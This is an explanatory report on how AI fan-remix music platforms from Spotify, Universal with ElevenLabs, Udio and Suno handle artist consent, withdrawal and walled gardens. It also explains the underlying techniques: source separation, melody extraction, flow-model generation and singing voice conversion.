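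Artists could not realistically approve each version themselves. The Irish Times' *Spotify chief defends AI-generated music* (2026) reports that Norström told investors the tool would allow "one song to become 10,000 songs". Artists will have to decide in advance which types of use to allow, and their control will depend largely on how finely a service divides those types.

Warner and Suno have published the most specific list of what artists can control. When they settled in November 2025, they said that artists and songwriters would control whether and how their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions appear in new AI-generated music. The list covers outputs and does not mention training, although Suno later trained v6 partly on music licensed from Warner. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, has promised artists detailed controls over how fans use their songs and styles,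 but Udio has not published them.

Spotify said in October 2025 that artists and rights holders would choose "if and how to participate", which implies more than a yes-or-no choice. But RouteNote, a music distributor, wrote after the Merlin agreement that Spotify had still not confirmed what creative controls artists would get or whether they could approve particular uses.

| Use | Why an artist might refuse it separately | Known separate choice |
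|---|---|---|
| Training a model on the recordings | The artist cannot easily undo it later | None confirmed |
| Remixing a recording | Fans may make the song sound cheap or ridiculous | Spotify's basic offer, together with covers |
| Using the artist's voice on other material | The voice may sing words the artist never agreed to | Promised by Warner and Suno |
| Mashups with particular artists | The artist may dislike the other act, or its views | None known |
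| New or explicit lyrics | The artist may have young fans, or strong beliefs | None known |
| Political use | Listeners may take the song as an endorsement | None known |

A service could enforce some of these choices more easily than others. It could block a mashup by checking two names against a list. It could screen the lyrics a fan types for obscenity, though software would often miss sarcasm or a coded insult. Political use is harder to block because it may begin only after the fan has finished the song. In 2024 ABBA's label, which is part of Universal, asked Donald Trump's campaign to stop playing the band's recordings at rallies. A campaign might also use a fan version if it could download one.

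Agreeing to one product also doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to the next. Merlin signed a licence with ElevenLabs in August 2025, but it was for the song generator Eleven Music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Merlin signs Spotify licensing deal for AI-powered ‘fan-made’ covers and remixes* (2026). ElevenLabs has not announced that Merlin's labels will supply music to the fan platform.

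### Elf.Tech and Dream Track

Consent is much simpler when few people have to give it. In April 2023, an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd, and it spread widely before streaming services removed it. The Canadian singer Grimes responded by inviting anyone to make songs with an AI copy of her voice and offering to split the royalties equally. She could do this on her own because, as she pointed out, she had no label.

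About a week later Grimes opened Elf.Tech, which she had developed with the software company CreateSafe. Users uploaded their own singing and the software converted it into her voice. TuneCore later began distributing the results to streaming services, with half of the recording royalties going to her. She allowed almost any use of her voice, but warned that she might take down songs with truly toxic lyrics and asked people not to write about murdering babies. Fans and producers made hundreds of songs. A few had proper releases, including "Cold Touch" by the Australian producer Kito, but none became a major hit. In 2024 CreateSafe raised $4.6 million for Triniti, a platform offering similar tools to other artists.

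YouTube's Dream Track, which opened in November 2023, was a more cautious experiment. About 100 American video makers could type an idea, choose one of nine singers and get up to 30 seconds of a new song in that singer's AI-generated voice. John Legend, Sia and Charli XCX were among the nine. YouTube did not publish what it paid them or what else they had agreed to. Charli XCX said in the announcement that she had been cautious when YouTube approached her and still was.

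The following June, YouTube said it did not plan to expand Dream Track, though it was talking to labels about other experiments. It later used the name for a tool that generates instrumental music for short videos. In late 2024, it tested a feature that let some users restyle songs from a selected list. That feature was much closer to what Spotify and ElevenLabs are planning.

Grimes published her main terms before anyone made a song, and she could enforce or change them herself. The Dream Track singers agreed to a small trial with short clips. Universal and ElevenLabs need consent from far more people, most of whom share their songs with somebody else.

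### Bands, guests and estates

The credits for one Ariana Grande or Beyoncé song may list five writers, two producers and other collaborators. Cirisano said on On Point that all of them would need to opt in before Spotify's tool could use the song, and that probably not all of them would be signed to Universal. That requirement is stricter than US copyright law, which usually lets one co-owner license a song and gives many producers no veto. But a service that promises consent may have reason to go further than the law requires. A little-known co-writer could then keep a song off the service by declining, even if the star had agreed.

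When the artist is a band, it may be unclear who can consent for the group. A partnership agreement may settle this, but the members may never have written one. Pink Floyd finished a new mix of their album *Animals* in 2018 but did not release it until 2022, because Roger Waters and David Gilmour could not agree on the sleeve notes. Few bands would easily agree on whether to let strangers rework their whole catalogue. No service has said whether it will require consent from every member, a majority, or only whoever manages the band's account.

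An artist who has refused to let fans make AI versions of her own songs may still appear as a guest on a participating artist's hit. The service could exclude that song, remove her vocal from it or treat the main artist's consent as enough. Excluding the song is the safest option, but it would keep out a lot of recent pop and hip-hop, where guest verses are common.

When an artist has died, the heirs usually decide. In 2023, with the support of John Lennon's widow, Yoko Ono, the Beatles released "Now and Then", which used software to isolate his voice from an old cassette. A year later, Tupac Shakur's estate threatened to sue Drake for imitating the rapper's voice with AI in "Taylor Made Freestyle", and Drake took the track down. Heirs may have to guess what the artist would have wanted, and they have a financial interest in deciding that the artist would have agreed.

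Artists who sold their songs are another difficult case. Bob Dylan sold his songwriting catalogue to Universal in 2020. Universal could still ask him for consent as the participating songwriter, or make the decision itself as the owner. Its announcements with Spotify and ElevenLabs are compatible with either.

### Who has signed up

Spotify seems to have too few artists to launch so far. Luiga told a Morgan Stanley conference in November that the company believed its product was ready but still needed artists' agreement. Schwarzkopp reported him as saying that it made no sense to launch with too few artists because the product would not be good. He would not say how many had joined, because he thought the labels should answer that. He said Universal was working to persuade its artists, but that the idea was new to them and artists think differently from finance people.

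In February, Spotify blamed the delay on missing licences. By November it had several, but was still short of individual artists. Söderström had played down the need for a full catalogue in August, pointing out that Spotify itself started without large parts of the world's music and that the Beatles and Metallica took years to arrive. But missing artists are a bigger problem for the new tool, because someone who could not find the Beatles on Spotify in 2010 could listen to something else, while a fan who pays extra to remix a favourite singer has little use for a tool without that singer.

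Current stars are harder to sign than some veterans, according to a single unnamed source in a Financial Times report relayed by Music Business Worldwide. The claim fits the way Spotify has promoted the tool. At a Goldman Sachs conference in September, Söderström said that an artist from the 1980s or 1990s currently has to hope that another artist will cover or remix an old song, but with the new tool can hope that all their fans will. A current star needs this much less, and may worry that many fan versions will distract from her next single.

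Some reports on the tool also mention Olivia Rodrigo, who records for Universal. She told The Hollywood Reporter in October that she would never use AI in her music and called this a "hard line". She was talking about how she makes her own records, and she has not said publicly whether fans may remix them. A singer could consistently refuse to use AI herself and still let fans remix her songs with it, although Rodrigo sounds hard to persuade.

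Spotify says independent musicians have been keener. Söderström called their enthusiasm "striking" but gave no figures. The Merlin and Believe agreements give artists an option, but they aren't evidence that artists have used it.

Universal will presumably approach many of the same people for the ElevenLabs platform that it has been approaching for Spotify. Those who have declined to join a service with 300 million subscribers may see even less reason to join one with no audience yet, though a smaller platform might suit an artist who wants to experiment without much attention.

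### How free the choice is

Damon Krukowski, who played in the band Galaxie 500, is legislative director of United Musicians and Allied Workers (UMAW), an American labour group. He told On Point that the largest music companies were making these decisions without consulting any of the musicians he knew. He also doubted that an opt-in offers much of a choice. He said streaming brings in 84% of US recorded-music revenue, so professional musicians cannot afford to leave it and must accept whatever terms Spotify and the major labels negotiate.

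His argument is stronger for streaming as a whole than for remixes. A band that refuses Spotify's remix tool can still earn from its original songs on the service. But refusing could cost the band more if the tool succeeds. Söderström promotes the tool by saying that a fan's remix increases the original artist's share of the streaming pool. Unless the pool grows, that extra share must come from other artists, including those who refused. The pressure to join would be slight at first and would grow as remixes became more popular.

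Artists also depend on the company asking for their consent. Universal would profit from a successful remix service, and it decides how much to spend on recording and promoting an artist's next album. There is no public evidence that it has pressured anyone. The reported difficulty in signing stars suggests that famous artists, who have powerful managers and lawyers, feel able to refuse. It is much weaker evidence that young artists on a first contract, with an album awaiting a release date, feel the same.

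Artists would also need to know the terms to make an informed choice. Hypebot noted that the Spotify and Believe announcement did not include royalty rates or how the companies would divide the revenue. Artists may learn more privately, and Believe's second step is supposed to give them information before they decide. But if the terms are confidential, a manager cannot easily compare Spotify's offer with one from ElevenLabs or Udio, or find out whether another artist got a better deal.

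Several organisations want artists to have more say before a label signs a deal. In 2023 the Council of Music Makers, which brings together British bodies for recording artists, managers, producers, musicians and songwriters, called on technology companies and rights holders to get explicit consent from individual music makers before training AI on their work. It said they should not infer consent from a label's agreement or a musician's failure to opt out. A service that asks artists about remixes but relies on the label's permission for training would not meet that standard.

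In the United States, the manager Irving Azoff responded to Universal's settlement with Udio on behalf of the Music Artists Coalition, which he founded. He said the industry often talks about partnership but "artists end up on the sidelines with scraps", and called for creative control, fair pay and clarity about the deals.

Spotify's executives say they share many of these aims. Söderström promised in February to build the tool "with artists' support, not around them", and Norström said that Spotify "will not do deals that aren't good for artists", according to Music Business Worldwide's *spotify eyes ai derivatives as new revenue stream for artists*. Norström has argued that fans are already making such music with "rogue" tools, and that Spotify wants to be the legal and controlled alternative. That is a good reason for an artist to prefer Spotify's tool to an unlicensed one, but it does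 not address Krukowski's complaint that musicians had no part in negotiating the terms.

### Changing one's mind

No service has published rules for artists who join and later want to leave. The effect of leaving would depend on how the software uses their songs.

Suppose the service keeps a singer's recordings in a library and fetches one only when a fan asks to remix it. The service can immediately stop fans from making new versions by removing her songs from the library. It can also delete or silence the versions fans have already made if they exist only on its own computers, although some paying users will be upset to lose their work.

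When TikTok's licence with Universal expired at the end of January 2024, TikTok muted existing videos that used the label's recordings. It later removed songs in which Universal's publishing arm held a share, including some released by other labels. Most of the music did not return until the companies reached a new agreement in May, though songs by Taylor Swift, who owns many of her recordings, were back in April. If Universal and ElevenLabs do not renew their multi-year agreement, thousands of fan versions could disappear in the same way, whatever the artists want.

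Leaving is much harder if the company has trained a model on the singer's recordings. Deleting the files doesn't change the model, and what it learned from them is hard to remove because it is spread across millions or billions of numbers and mixed with what it learned from other recordings. The only reliable remedy is to train a new model without her songs. Few companies would pay to do that for one artist, but whenever they train a replacement, they could exclude everyone who has withdrawn and then stop using the old model. Suno, for instance, trained v6 from scratch about a year after releasing v5.

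Researchers in a field called machine unlearning have looked for cheaper ways to remove material from a trained model. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft adjusted a language model so that it seemed to have forgotten the Harry Potter books. Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested that model the following year and could still extract more knowledge of the books than a model that had forgotten them should have had. These experiments involved text, and music models may behave differently, but the results give singers reason to be wary of any promise to erase their songs from a finished model.

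If a singer withdraws, the company could block requests that mention her and reject outputs that sound too much like her records. To fans, she would seem to have left, but the model would still contain what it had learned from her and could use it in songs for other people. A voice model built for one singer is much easier to remove if the company stores it separately and can delete it.

Fans' reactions can also become training material. Söderström said in August that Spotify would first release the tool to some users as a research preview. These users will remix a favourite artist's songs and choose the better of two versions, and Spotify will use their choices to improve its model, Music Business Worldwide reported. An artist who later withdrew could take her songs out of the tool, but Spotify would probably keep the improvements from her fans' choices.

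A contract could deal with much of this before an artist joins. It could require the company to delete her voice model within a fixed number of days, leave her recordings out of the next version and keep paying her while the old model is in use. It could also specify what happens to the remixes her fans have already made. Universal and ElevenLabs have not said whether participating artists will get any of these terms.

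## How the software makes a new version of a song

Universal and ElevenLabs have not published the design of their platform, which Universal Music Group describes only as "now in development". But researchers have published working systems for every stage of making a new version of a song, and ElevenLabs already sells music software that it could build on.

Suppose a fan picks a song that a woman recorded with an acoustic guitar and types "this folk song as a dance track in another voice". A service could handle the request in five steps: separate the voice from the guitar; extract the melody, words, chords and tempo; generate a dance backing; convert the voice; and mix the result. Some newer systems combine several of these steps in one model, but they have most of the same problems.

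### Separating the voice from the guitar

Studios usually record voices and instruments on separate tracks, and a label that still has those tracks can provide them. Otherwise, software has to estimate them from the finished recording, a process engineers call source separation.

The software turns the recording into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. A model trained on songs whose separate tracks are available then estimates how much of each cell's energy comes from the voice. Voices and guitars share many frequencies, so the model often has to use the surrounding music to estimate which of them made a sound.

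Researchers usually score the result with the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), measured in decibels:

SDR = 10 log₁₀ ( ‖y‖² / ‖ŷ − y‖² )

Here y is the real vocal track, ŷ is the software's estimate of it, and ‖ ‖² means total energy. The error has as much energy as the voice at 0 dB, a tenth as much at 10 dB, and a hundredth as much at 20 dB.

*SubRoformer* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 12.6 dB for vocals on a standard set of 50 test songs. HT Demucs, a popular older system, scored 7.9 dB. The error fell from about 16% of the vocal's energy to about 5.5%. Guitars are harder. The test groups them with everything else that isn't voice, bass or drums, and the new system scored only 9.3 dB on that group.

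Small differences in the ratio between systems mean little. *Real-Time Music Source Separation on a Low-Power Audio DSP* (2026) reports that two ways of calculating it differed by up to 1.3 dB on the same tracks. The ratio can also miss things that listeners notice, so *Beyond SDR* (2026) adds other tests, such as whether notes start within 50 milliseconds of the right time. A late drum could harm a dance track more than a faint trace of guitar behind the voice.

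### Extracting the tune and the words

A pitch tracker typically measures the singer's pitch 50 or 100 times a second. Many of these measurements capture her vibrato and the way she slides between notes, but a cover needs only the tune. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a complete system for making covers. The system therefore keeps only about six pitch values a second and subtracts the song's median pitch from each. This leaves the shape of the tune without its key or the singer's range, so a man can sing it an octave lower.

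Speech recognition can transcribe the words, or the publisher can supply them. The software may also need to know exactly when the singer sings each word. *MPEcho* (Lee, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds the start and end of every phoneme, a single speech sound such as the "f" in "folk". In tests on Mandarin singing, the tool was off by 33 milliseconds on average, compared with 234 for a standard alignment tool.

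Software finds the chords by adding up the energy at each of the twelve notes in an octave and looking for familiar combinations. It finds the tempo by looking for regular bursts of energy. To turn a folk song at 90 beats per minute into a dance track at 125, it has to fit the tune into 72% of its original time. *SongEcho* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the tempo by stretching or squeezing the list of pitches, which avoids the damage that speeding up recorded audio can cause.

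Extracting more information from the original song keeps the new version closer to it, but this can conflict with the fan's request. The Qwen team tried a fuller description of the song's harmony, which carried over so much of the original arrangement that the model became worse at following the requested style.

### Generating a dance backing

Stereo audio at studio quality contains 96,000 numbers per second, too many for a model to plan a whole song one number at a time, so music models work with compressed versions. The Qwen system uses two, and the coarser one represents each second of music with 25 codes chosen from a list of 32,768. A three-minute song becomes a sequence of 4,500 codes, which a model can predict one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words.

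The codes use about 3,800 times less data than a CD, so they can hold only a rough outline of a real performance. A second model fills in the detail, using a finer compressed version with 128 numbers for every 25th of a second, and a decoder turns those numbers back into sound. The snap of the new snare drum comes from what the models learned in training, not from the folk recording. The consent of the artists whose music trained the models therefore matters even when the fan's chosen song is fully licensed.

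The second model is a flow model, a close relative of the diffusion models that generate images. During training, the software mixes the compressed version of a real song with random noise:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

In this formula, x₀ is the song, ε is the noise, and t sets the proportions, from 0 (only the song) to 1 (only noise). The model learns which direction leads from a noisy mixture back towards the song. To make new music, it starts with pure noise at t = 1 and moves towards t = 0 in small steps, guided by a text description and perhaps by lyrics or a tune. The system in *DiffRhythm* (2025) generates a song of 4 minutes 45 seconds this way in ten seconds.

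The same formula offers a simple way to remix a song. Instead of starting with pure noise, the service adds some noise to the fan's song and has the model clean it up as a dance track. Chenlin Meng and colleagues at Stanford introduced this approach for images in 2021. The result depends heavily on how much noise the service adds.

At t = 0.2, the mixture is 80% song and 20% noise. If the two started with equal energy, the song now has 16 times the noise's energy, because energy is proportional to the square of amplitude. The singer's voice, the words and the guitar pattern survive. The fan gets much the same folk recording with a slightly different texture.

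At t = 0.8 the proportions are reversed, and the noise has 16 times the energy of the song. Fine detail disappears first, so the model may keep little more than the broad pattern of loud and quiet passages. It can now generate a dance track, but it may well lose the tune. The method also keeps the original timing, so the dance track would still run at 90 beats per minute unless the service changed the tempo first.

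No setting reliably keeps the tune while replacing everything else. Cover systems therefore usually start from pure noise and supply the tune separately. Li and colleagues added this ability to ACE-Step, an open song generator. At each moment in the song, their software multiplies the generator's internal numbers by one set of values calculated partly from the tune and adds another set. They trained about 49 million new parameters to do this and left the original generator unchanged.

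The choice of t also matters legally, because a US label controls only new versions that alter the "actual sounds" of its recording. A version made at t = 0.2 very probably does that, while one made at t = 1 starts from only noise. There is no obvious point between these values at which a remix becomes a new recording, but a service that has the label's permission does not need to find one.

### Changing the voice

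If a fan wants to hear a particular man sing a song that a woman recorded, the service can convert her performance into his voice. Voice conversion treats a performance as three things: the content (the sequence of speech sounds), the pitch at each moment, and the singer's identity, which listeners hear as timbre. The software keeps the content and pitch and replaces the identity.

*YingMusic-SVC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate encoders for the content of a vocal, its pitch and the singer's identity. Because it is hard to extract the content without also capturing the sound of the original voice, the system converts each training vocal into a randomly chosen voice first, so that less of the original singer's sound carries over. A flow model then combines the original singer's content and pitch with the new singer's identity. To convert a woman's voice to a man's or the reverse,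 the software also shifts the pitch by an octave.

YingMusic-SVC can imitate a singer it has never trained on, using only a reference recording, so a ban on training with a singer's music would not stop people from copying the singer's voice. The service also has to control which reference recordings its software accepts.

Chen and colleagues measured how much separating the vocals from a song damages them before conversion. They converted 100 short clips into five voices, first from the clean studio lead vocals and then from vocals that their own software had separated from the full songs. The table shows the results for the complete system.

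| Measure | Studio vocal | Separated vocal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong characters in a software transcript | 9.3% | 18.9% |
| Match with the original pitch | 98.1% | 89.8% |
| Naturalness, rated by listeners out of 5 | 4.26 | 3.91 |
| Similarity to the target singer, rated out of 5 | 3.08 | 3.06 |

Separation doubled the errors in the words but hardly changed how much the result sounded like the target singer. Some of those errors come from the transcription software, which also makes mistakes on singing, but that affects both columns. Only ten people took the listening test, rating 20 clips. Still, it suggests that Universal could improve the platform considerably by supplying original vocal tracks wherever it has them.

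Backing singers cause much of the trouble. If some of their harmony remains in the separated vocal, a pitch tracker may follow the wrong person, and the converted voice may crack or go off key. Chen and colleagues deliberately trained their system on vocals contaminated with harmonies. *Poly-SVC* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a converter that preserves the leftover harmony along with the lead melody. The problem affects many pop choruses, but not a folk singer accompanied only by a guitar.

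The most thorough recent comparison of singing software is the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025. More than 60 teams registered, but only seven submitted systems, partly because some had poor results at the deadline. The organisers evaluated 33 entries, including baselines and real recordings, and collected 480 ratings for each one in the listening tests (Violeta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results*).

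The best systems scored about 3.7 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.9 for real singing. On singer identity, five systems showed no statistically significant difference from real recordings. But the teams' task was easier than the fan's request, because they had to change a singer's style, for example from plain to breathy, while keeping the same singer. In the 2023 contest, which involved swapping singers, listeners matched the best system's output to the target singer 65% of the time, compared with 80% for real recordings.

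Singing style is still difficult to reproduce. Listeners judged that the software had achieved a breathy voice only 37% of the time, sliding notes 43% and vibrato 44%. Violeta and colleagues suspect that these styles are difficult because the sound changes continually within a note. A folk singer may use all three in one verse, so a conversion could sound like the right person and still miss much of what made the performance moving.

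### Mixing the parts

In its simplest form, the last step adds the converted voice to the instrumental track. YingMusic-SVC does this after multiplying the instrumental by a number that sets its loudness. For the fan's version, the service would use the new dance backing instead of the old guitar.

A professional mix also requires software to line up the woman's phrases with the beat, because she probably sped up and slowed down slightly as she sang, while a dance beat stays constant. The separated voice may also carry some guitar and the echo of the original room. Heavy drums can hide these leftover sounds, but the sounds may become obvious when the beat drops out. At this stage, the service might also add a watermark, an inaudible signal that helps software recognise the track later.

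### Wrong words and lost tunes

When software sings a whole song from scratch, its main failures are mumbled words and a wrong tune. A fan may forgive a strange drum sound, but not these errors. Three studies from 2026 measured both.

Li and colleagues tested SongEcho on 90 English songs that people had made with Suno. Its vocals were within half a semitone of the original pitch 71% of the time, but about 30% of the phonemes were wrong, according to speech recognition software. These errors came partly from ACE-Step, which got 42% of the phonemes wrong even without a tune to follow. In a separate test, 33 listeners gave SongEcho's covers an average of 3.8 to 3.9 out of 5 for overall preference, well above two other methods.

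Lee and colleagues suspected that the generator needed the exact timing of each phoneme, or speech sound. They added this timing to SongEcho, retrained both versions on Mandarin pop and traditional songs, and compared them on a set of 131 songs. The share of wrong phonemes fell from 45.6% to 18.7%, and the accuracy of the tune hardly changed. When they supplied the timing without the tune, the words were still more accurate, but pitch accuracy fell to 7%.

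After further tuning, the new system received an overall score of 3.57 from 25 listeners, compared with 2.92 for the old one. It still sang nearly one in five sounds incorrectly, and it can handle only one singer at a time.

The Qwen team compared its system with commercial ones on 200 reference songs. All the songs were AI-generated because Suno's tools did not accept real songs for this purpose. The Qwen system ran in a strict mode, where it received the tune of every sung section, and a loose mode, where it received one example of each type of section, such as a single chorus.

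| System | Average melody error, in semitones | Wrong phonemes | Match with requested genre, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Music, strict | 1.48 | 19.3% | 5.9 |
| Qwen-Music, loose | 1.80 | 17.5% | 7.3 |
| Suno v5.5 | 2.00 | 5.8% | 8.3 |
| Suno v5 | 1.87 | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax Cover | 1.89 | 25.4% | 5.4 |

A semitone is the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano, so an average error of 1.48 semitones is more than one key. Occasional large errors could produce that average even if most notes were in tune. For example, a system that sang perfectly 88% of the time and was an octave off for the rest would score about the same.

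A fan who wants a dance version faces a trade-off between keeping the original tune and matching the new genre. The strict mode followed the tune best but did much worse on genre than the loose mode. Suno v5.5 had the clearest words and the best genre match, but strayed furthest from the tune. Qwen's system made far more mistakes with words in covers than in new songs, where it got 6.1% of the phonemes wrong. Fitting words to an existing tune seems harder than writing a tune to suit them, although the two tests used different lyrics.

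Many of these errors disappear if the service keeps the woman's real vocal and generates only the backing, because the words and tune still come from her recording. This limits how much the song can change, since a recorded voice can be sped up or moved to another key only so far before it sounds unnatural. That limit may be worth accepting for a service whose main attraction is famous recordings.

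Li and colleagues also point out that SongEcho cannot reinterpret a song as Whitney Houston did in her version of "I Will Always Love You", where she changed the expression and timing as well as the style. SongEcho follows the melody it receives, so it cannot lengthen a note on its own to suit the lyrics. A person would have to edit the melody or sing the changes first.

### Where the artist's work enters

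The fan sees one button, but the folk singer's work can reach the new track in three different ways.

| Design | What the service takes from the singer | What an opt-in rule has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Editing her audio | Her recorded voice or guitar, which remains in the new track | Which recordings the software may open |
| Regenerating the song | The tune, words and chords, with new sounds throughout | Which songs the software may analyse, and whose music trained the generator |
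| Using a model trained on her | Patterns learned from her recordings before any fan made a request | Which recordings enter training, and what fans may do with the model |

Editing is the easiest design to limit to participating artists. The service can keep a library of approved recordings and refuse everything else.

When the software regenerates a song, only the tune and words carry over from the original, so the songwriters' consent is especially important. The service can check which song the fan chose, but that check doesn't cover the music the generator learned from. A generator that learned house music from thousands of producers will use what it learned in the dance backing, whether or not those producers agreed to take part.

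A model trained on the singer is the most flexible option, because it could produce songs she never recorded. It also requires the earliest consent, before the company trains the model, because withdrawing afterwards is so difficult.

A single request could involve all three designs. The service might keep the folk singer's guitar, regenerate her tune as a synthesiser line and generate the vocals with a model of the man's voice. "Only participating artists" could mean that the folk singer agreed, that both singers agreed, or that everyone whose music trained any of the models agreed. The last promise is much harder to keep, and Universal and ElevenLabs have not said which they mean.

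SongEcho shows how difficult it can be to trace training data. To avoid copyright problems, Li and colleagues trained their additions to ACE-Step only on AI-generated songs, 69,379 of them from Suno. But given how Suno trained its own models, musicians who never consented may have contributed indirectly to SongEcho. A service promising fully licensed training would have to check the origins of both its synthetic and real songs.

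### What ElevenLabs already has

ElevenLabs' newest music model is Music v2.5. According to the company's product documentation page *Eleven Music*, the model generates tracks of up to five minutes from a written description, with or without vocals. Users can also change the sound or lyrics of one section without changing the rest.

The closest existing feature to a remix tool is Audio Reference. A paying user uploads up to about 30 seconds of music, and the model makes a new track with a similar sound, tempo and mood. ElevenLabs says the feature "does not copy or remix the uploaded audio". It also warns that the feature is unreliable for changing genre, such as using a jazz reference for a rap track. A fan who uploaded the folk song would therefore get a different song that sounds similar, when she wanted the same tune in a new style.

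ElevenLabs also screens every reference for copyright problems before a customer can use it. A fan platform would need to accept the recordings that this screening is presumably meant to catch, so ElevenLabs will have to build new tools or considerably change its current ones. This is another possible reason to keep the new platform separate from its other music products.

A feature called Music Finetunes may be more useful. Customers upload tracks they own, and in five to ten minutes ElevenLabs adjusts a version of its model to the style of those tracks, including the instruments and the character of the vocals. Some large business customers can do this with catalogues they fully own, without the usual screening for other people's copyrights.

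Universal could use the same method to create a separate model for each participating artist. That would suit an opt-in service, since separate models are easier to delete. Neither company has said it plans to do this. It would be complicated because Universal often shares the rights in a song with other publishers.

ElevenLabs has made stronger claims about its training data than many of its competitors. Villpress reported that the company had a licence from the publisher Kobalt, as well as the one from Merlin, for the first version of Eleven Music. Its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said the company was "strictly using data we have access to", according to Data Phoenix's *ElevenLabs launches an AI music generator that creates full songs*.

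ElevenLabs later said that it had trained Music v2 exclusively on licensed data, according to Pulse 2.0's *ElevenLabs Introduces Music v2 With Advanced Genre Switching*. The company says that v2.5 builds on v2 and that it created Eleven Music with labels, publishers and artists, but the product page does not specify what data it used for v2.5. Even if all the data was licensed, some musicians on the recordings may not have agreed to its use.

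Licensed training data does not guarantee good music either. In a listener ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reproduced in the *Qwen-Music Technical Report* in July 2026, Eleven Music came tenth of the 14 systems shown. Suno v5.5 was first and Udio's v1.5 Allegro was thirteenth. The ranking does not identify the version of Eleven Music tested, and it compares new songs, so it is only a rough guide to how well ElevenLabs would remix an existing one.

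### Resemblance to artists who did not agree

If a fan asks for "another voice" without naming anyone, the software has to invent a singer, and the result may sound like a real one. This can happen by chance, because there are many singers and some of them sound alike. It is more likely if the model was trained on a particular singer's recordings, or if the fan describes a star in detail.

Music services try to prevent deliberate imitation by filtering requests. Suno blocks users from directly asking for a song in a known artist's likeness, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Villpress reported that the first version of Eleven Music had guardrails against references to specific artists and copyrighted lyrics. Such filters can detect an artist's name, but they are much less useful when a fan describes the voice instead, for example as "husky, melancholy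 young woman, almost whispering".

ElevenLabs could also compare the vocal in each finished track with a register of real singers' voices and reject the track if the vocal is too similar to any of them. Software can represent voices as lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. Chen and colleagues used such a measure to test their conversions.

A register containing only participating artists would leave out those who refused to take part, who most need protection. To protect them, ElevenLabs would have to analyse their recordings and store descriptions of their voices, and they might object to that too.

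It would also need a limit on how closely a generated voice could resemble a real singer's. In the 2025 challenge, even real recordings of the target singer received an identity score of only about 70%. If people are that unsure about real recordings, a strict limit would block many innocent versions, while a loose one would let through voices that some fans would be sure they recognised.

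## Keeping the new versions inside the service

A singer who lets fans remix her songs inside one app has not necessarily agreed to let the results appear on YouTube, in shops or on other people's playlists. Her label will usually want a closed service, where fans can play what they make but cannot download it or publish it elsewhere.

Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, gave two reasons for keeping fan versions inside the service in a January 2026 podcast interview, published in Billboard's *UMG’s Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* (2026). First, a fan version that leaves the service competes with the artist on Spotify, Apple Music or TikTok under her own name and with her own songs. Second, Universal has to persuade artists to opt in, and it did not expect to have "a very compelling pitch" if their music could end up anywhere. A closed service also makes it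 easier for an artist to withdraw later, because fans hold no copies.

Universal and ElevenLabs have not said whether fans will be able to download the versions they make. Nash said in the interview that the AI music services Universal supports were planning walled gardens. The ElevenLabs platform will therefore probably be closed too, although he spoke more than seven months before Universal's agreement with ElevenLabs.

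### Udio, Spotify and Suno

When Udio settled with Universal in October 2025, it immediately stopped downloads from a service that people were already paying for, Newsday (2025) reported. One Reddit user accused Universal of taking away "our democratic download freedoms", and many vowed to cancel their subscriptions. In early November, Udio let users retrieve their old songs for 48 hours, then shut downloads off again.

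Udio's new platform will not offer downloads either. Its chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said in May that most rights holders and artists would need "a highly controlled ecosystem" to be comfortable with the technology, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music* (2026). By then Merlin, Kobalt and Believe had joined Universal and Warner in licensing Udio, so he seems to be right about rights holders. Sanchez thought users might be able to take some songs off the platform in two to five years, if everyone involved agreed, and mentioned DJs and producers as possible customers.

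Spotify plans to keep fan versions inside its own service and make them available to all its users, who numbered 761 million a month early in 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide. In January, Nash had named Spotify as one of the places where fan versions should not end up. Four months later, Universal agreed to let Spotify host them. The two positions are compatible because Nash objected to fans making versions on one service and posting them on another, while Spotify will make and play them under a single licence. Still, an artist who fears that fan versions will distract from her new single may not be very reassured, because many of her listeners are already on Spotify.

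Suno, the main open alternative, was allowed to keep downloads, within limits, under its settlement with Warner. The terms announced in November 2025 would let free users play and share songs but not download them, while paying users would get a monthly download allowance and could buy more. Suno announced its download limits in August 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal*.

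Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer, defended this approach in a February memo titled "Open Studios, not walled gardens". He argued that neither streaming nor platforms for user-generated content would exist as we know them if the industry had locked music into closed systems over the past 25 years, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’* (2026). Streaming is a poor example, because subscribers cannot take songs out of Spotify either. YouTube supports his case better, because its users regularly upload other people's music and the labels have learned to earn money from it.

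Suno's users mostly make new songs, so its downloads have threatened individual artists less than downloadable remixes would. That may change, because Suno also plans to offer paid fan remixes, according to The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026).

### Filters and encrypted playback

A service can use a filter to check a fan's typed request and any lyrics or uploaded audio, and reject some requests before making anything. A filter that blocked every request containing the word "Queen" or "Prince" would also block requests for songs about royalty.

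Filters can also miss allusions. In its lawsuit against Udio, Universal described a prompt that hinted at the Temptations' 1964 recording of "My Girl" without naming the song or the group. According to the complaint, the result had the same chords as the original and a very similar melody and backing vocals. A remix platform can avoid much of this problem by having fans choose songs from a menu. It would still need to check any audio they upload, because a fan who claims to be adding her own voice might upload a recording of a singer who refused to take part.

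The service has to let fans hear the versions it makes without giving them a usable file. Removing the download button takes away only the easiest way to keep a song, because streaming still sends the audio to the fan's device. In July 2026, Udio adopted encrypted playback from BuyDRM. Advanced Television reported that it works with the protection systems of Google, Apple and Microsoft, which together cover most phones, computers and browsers.

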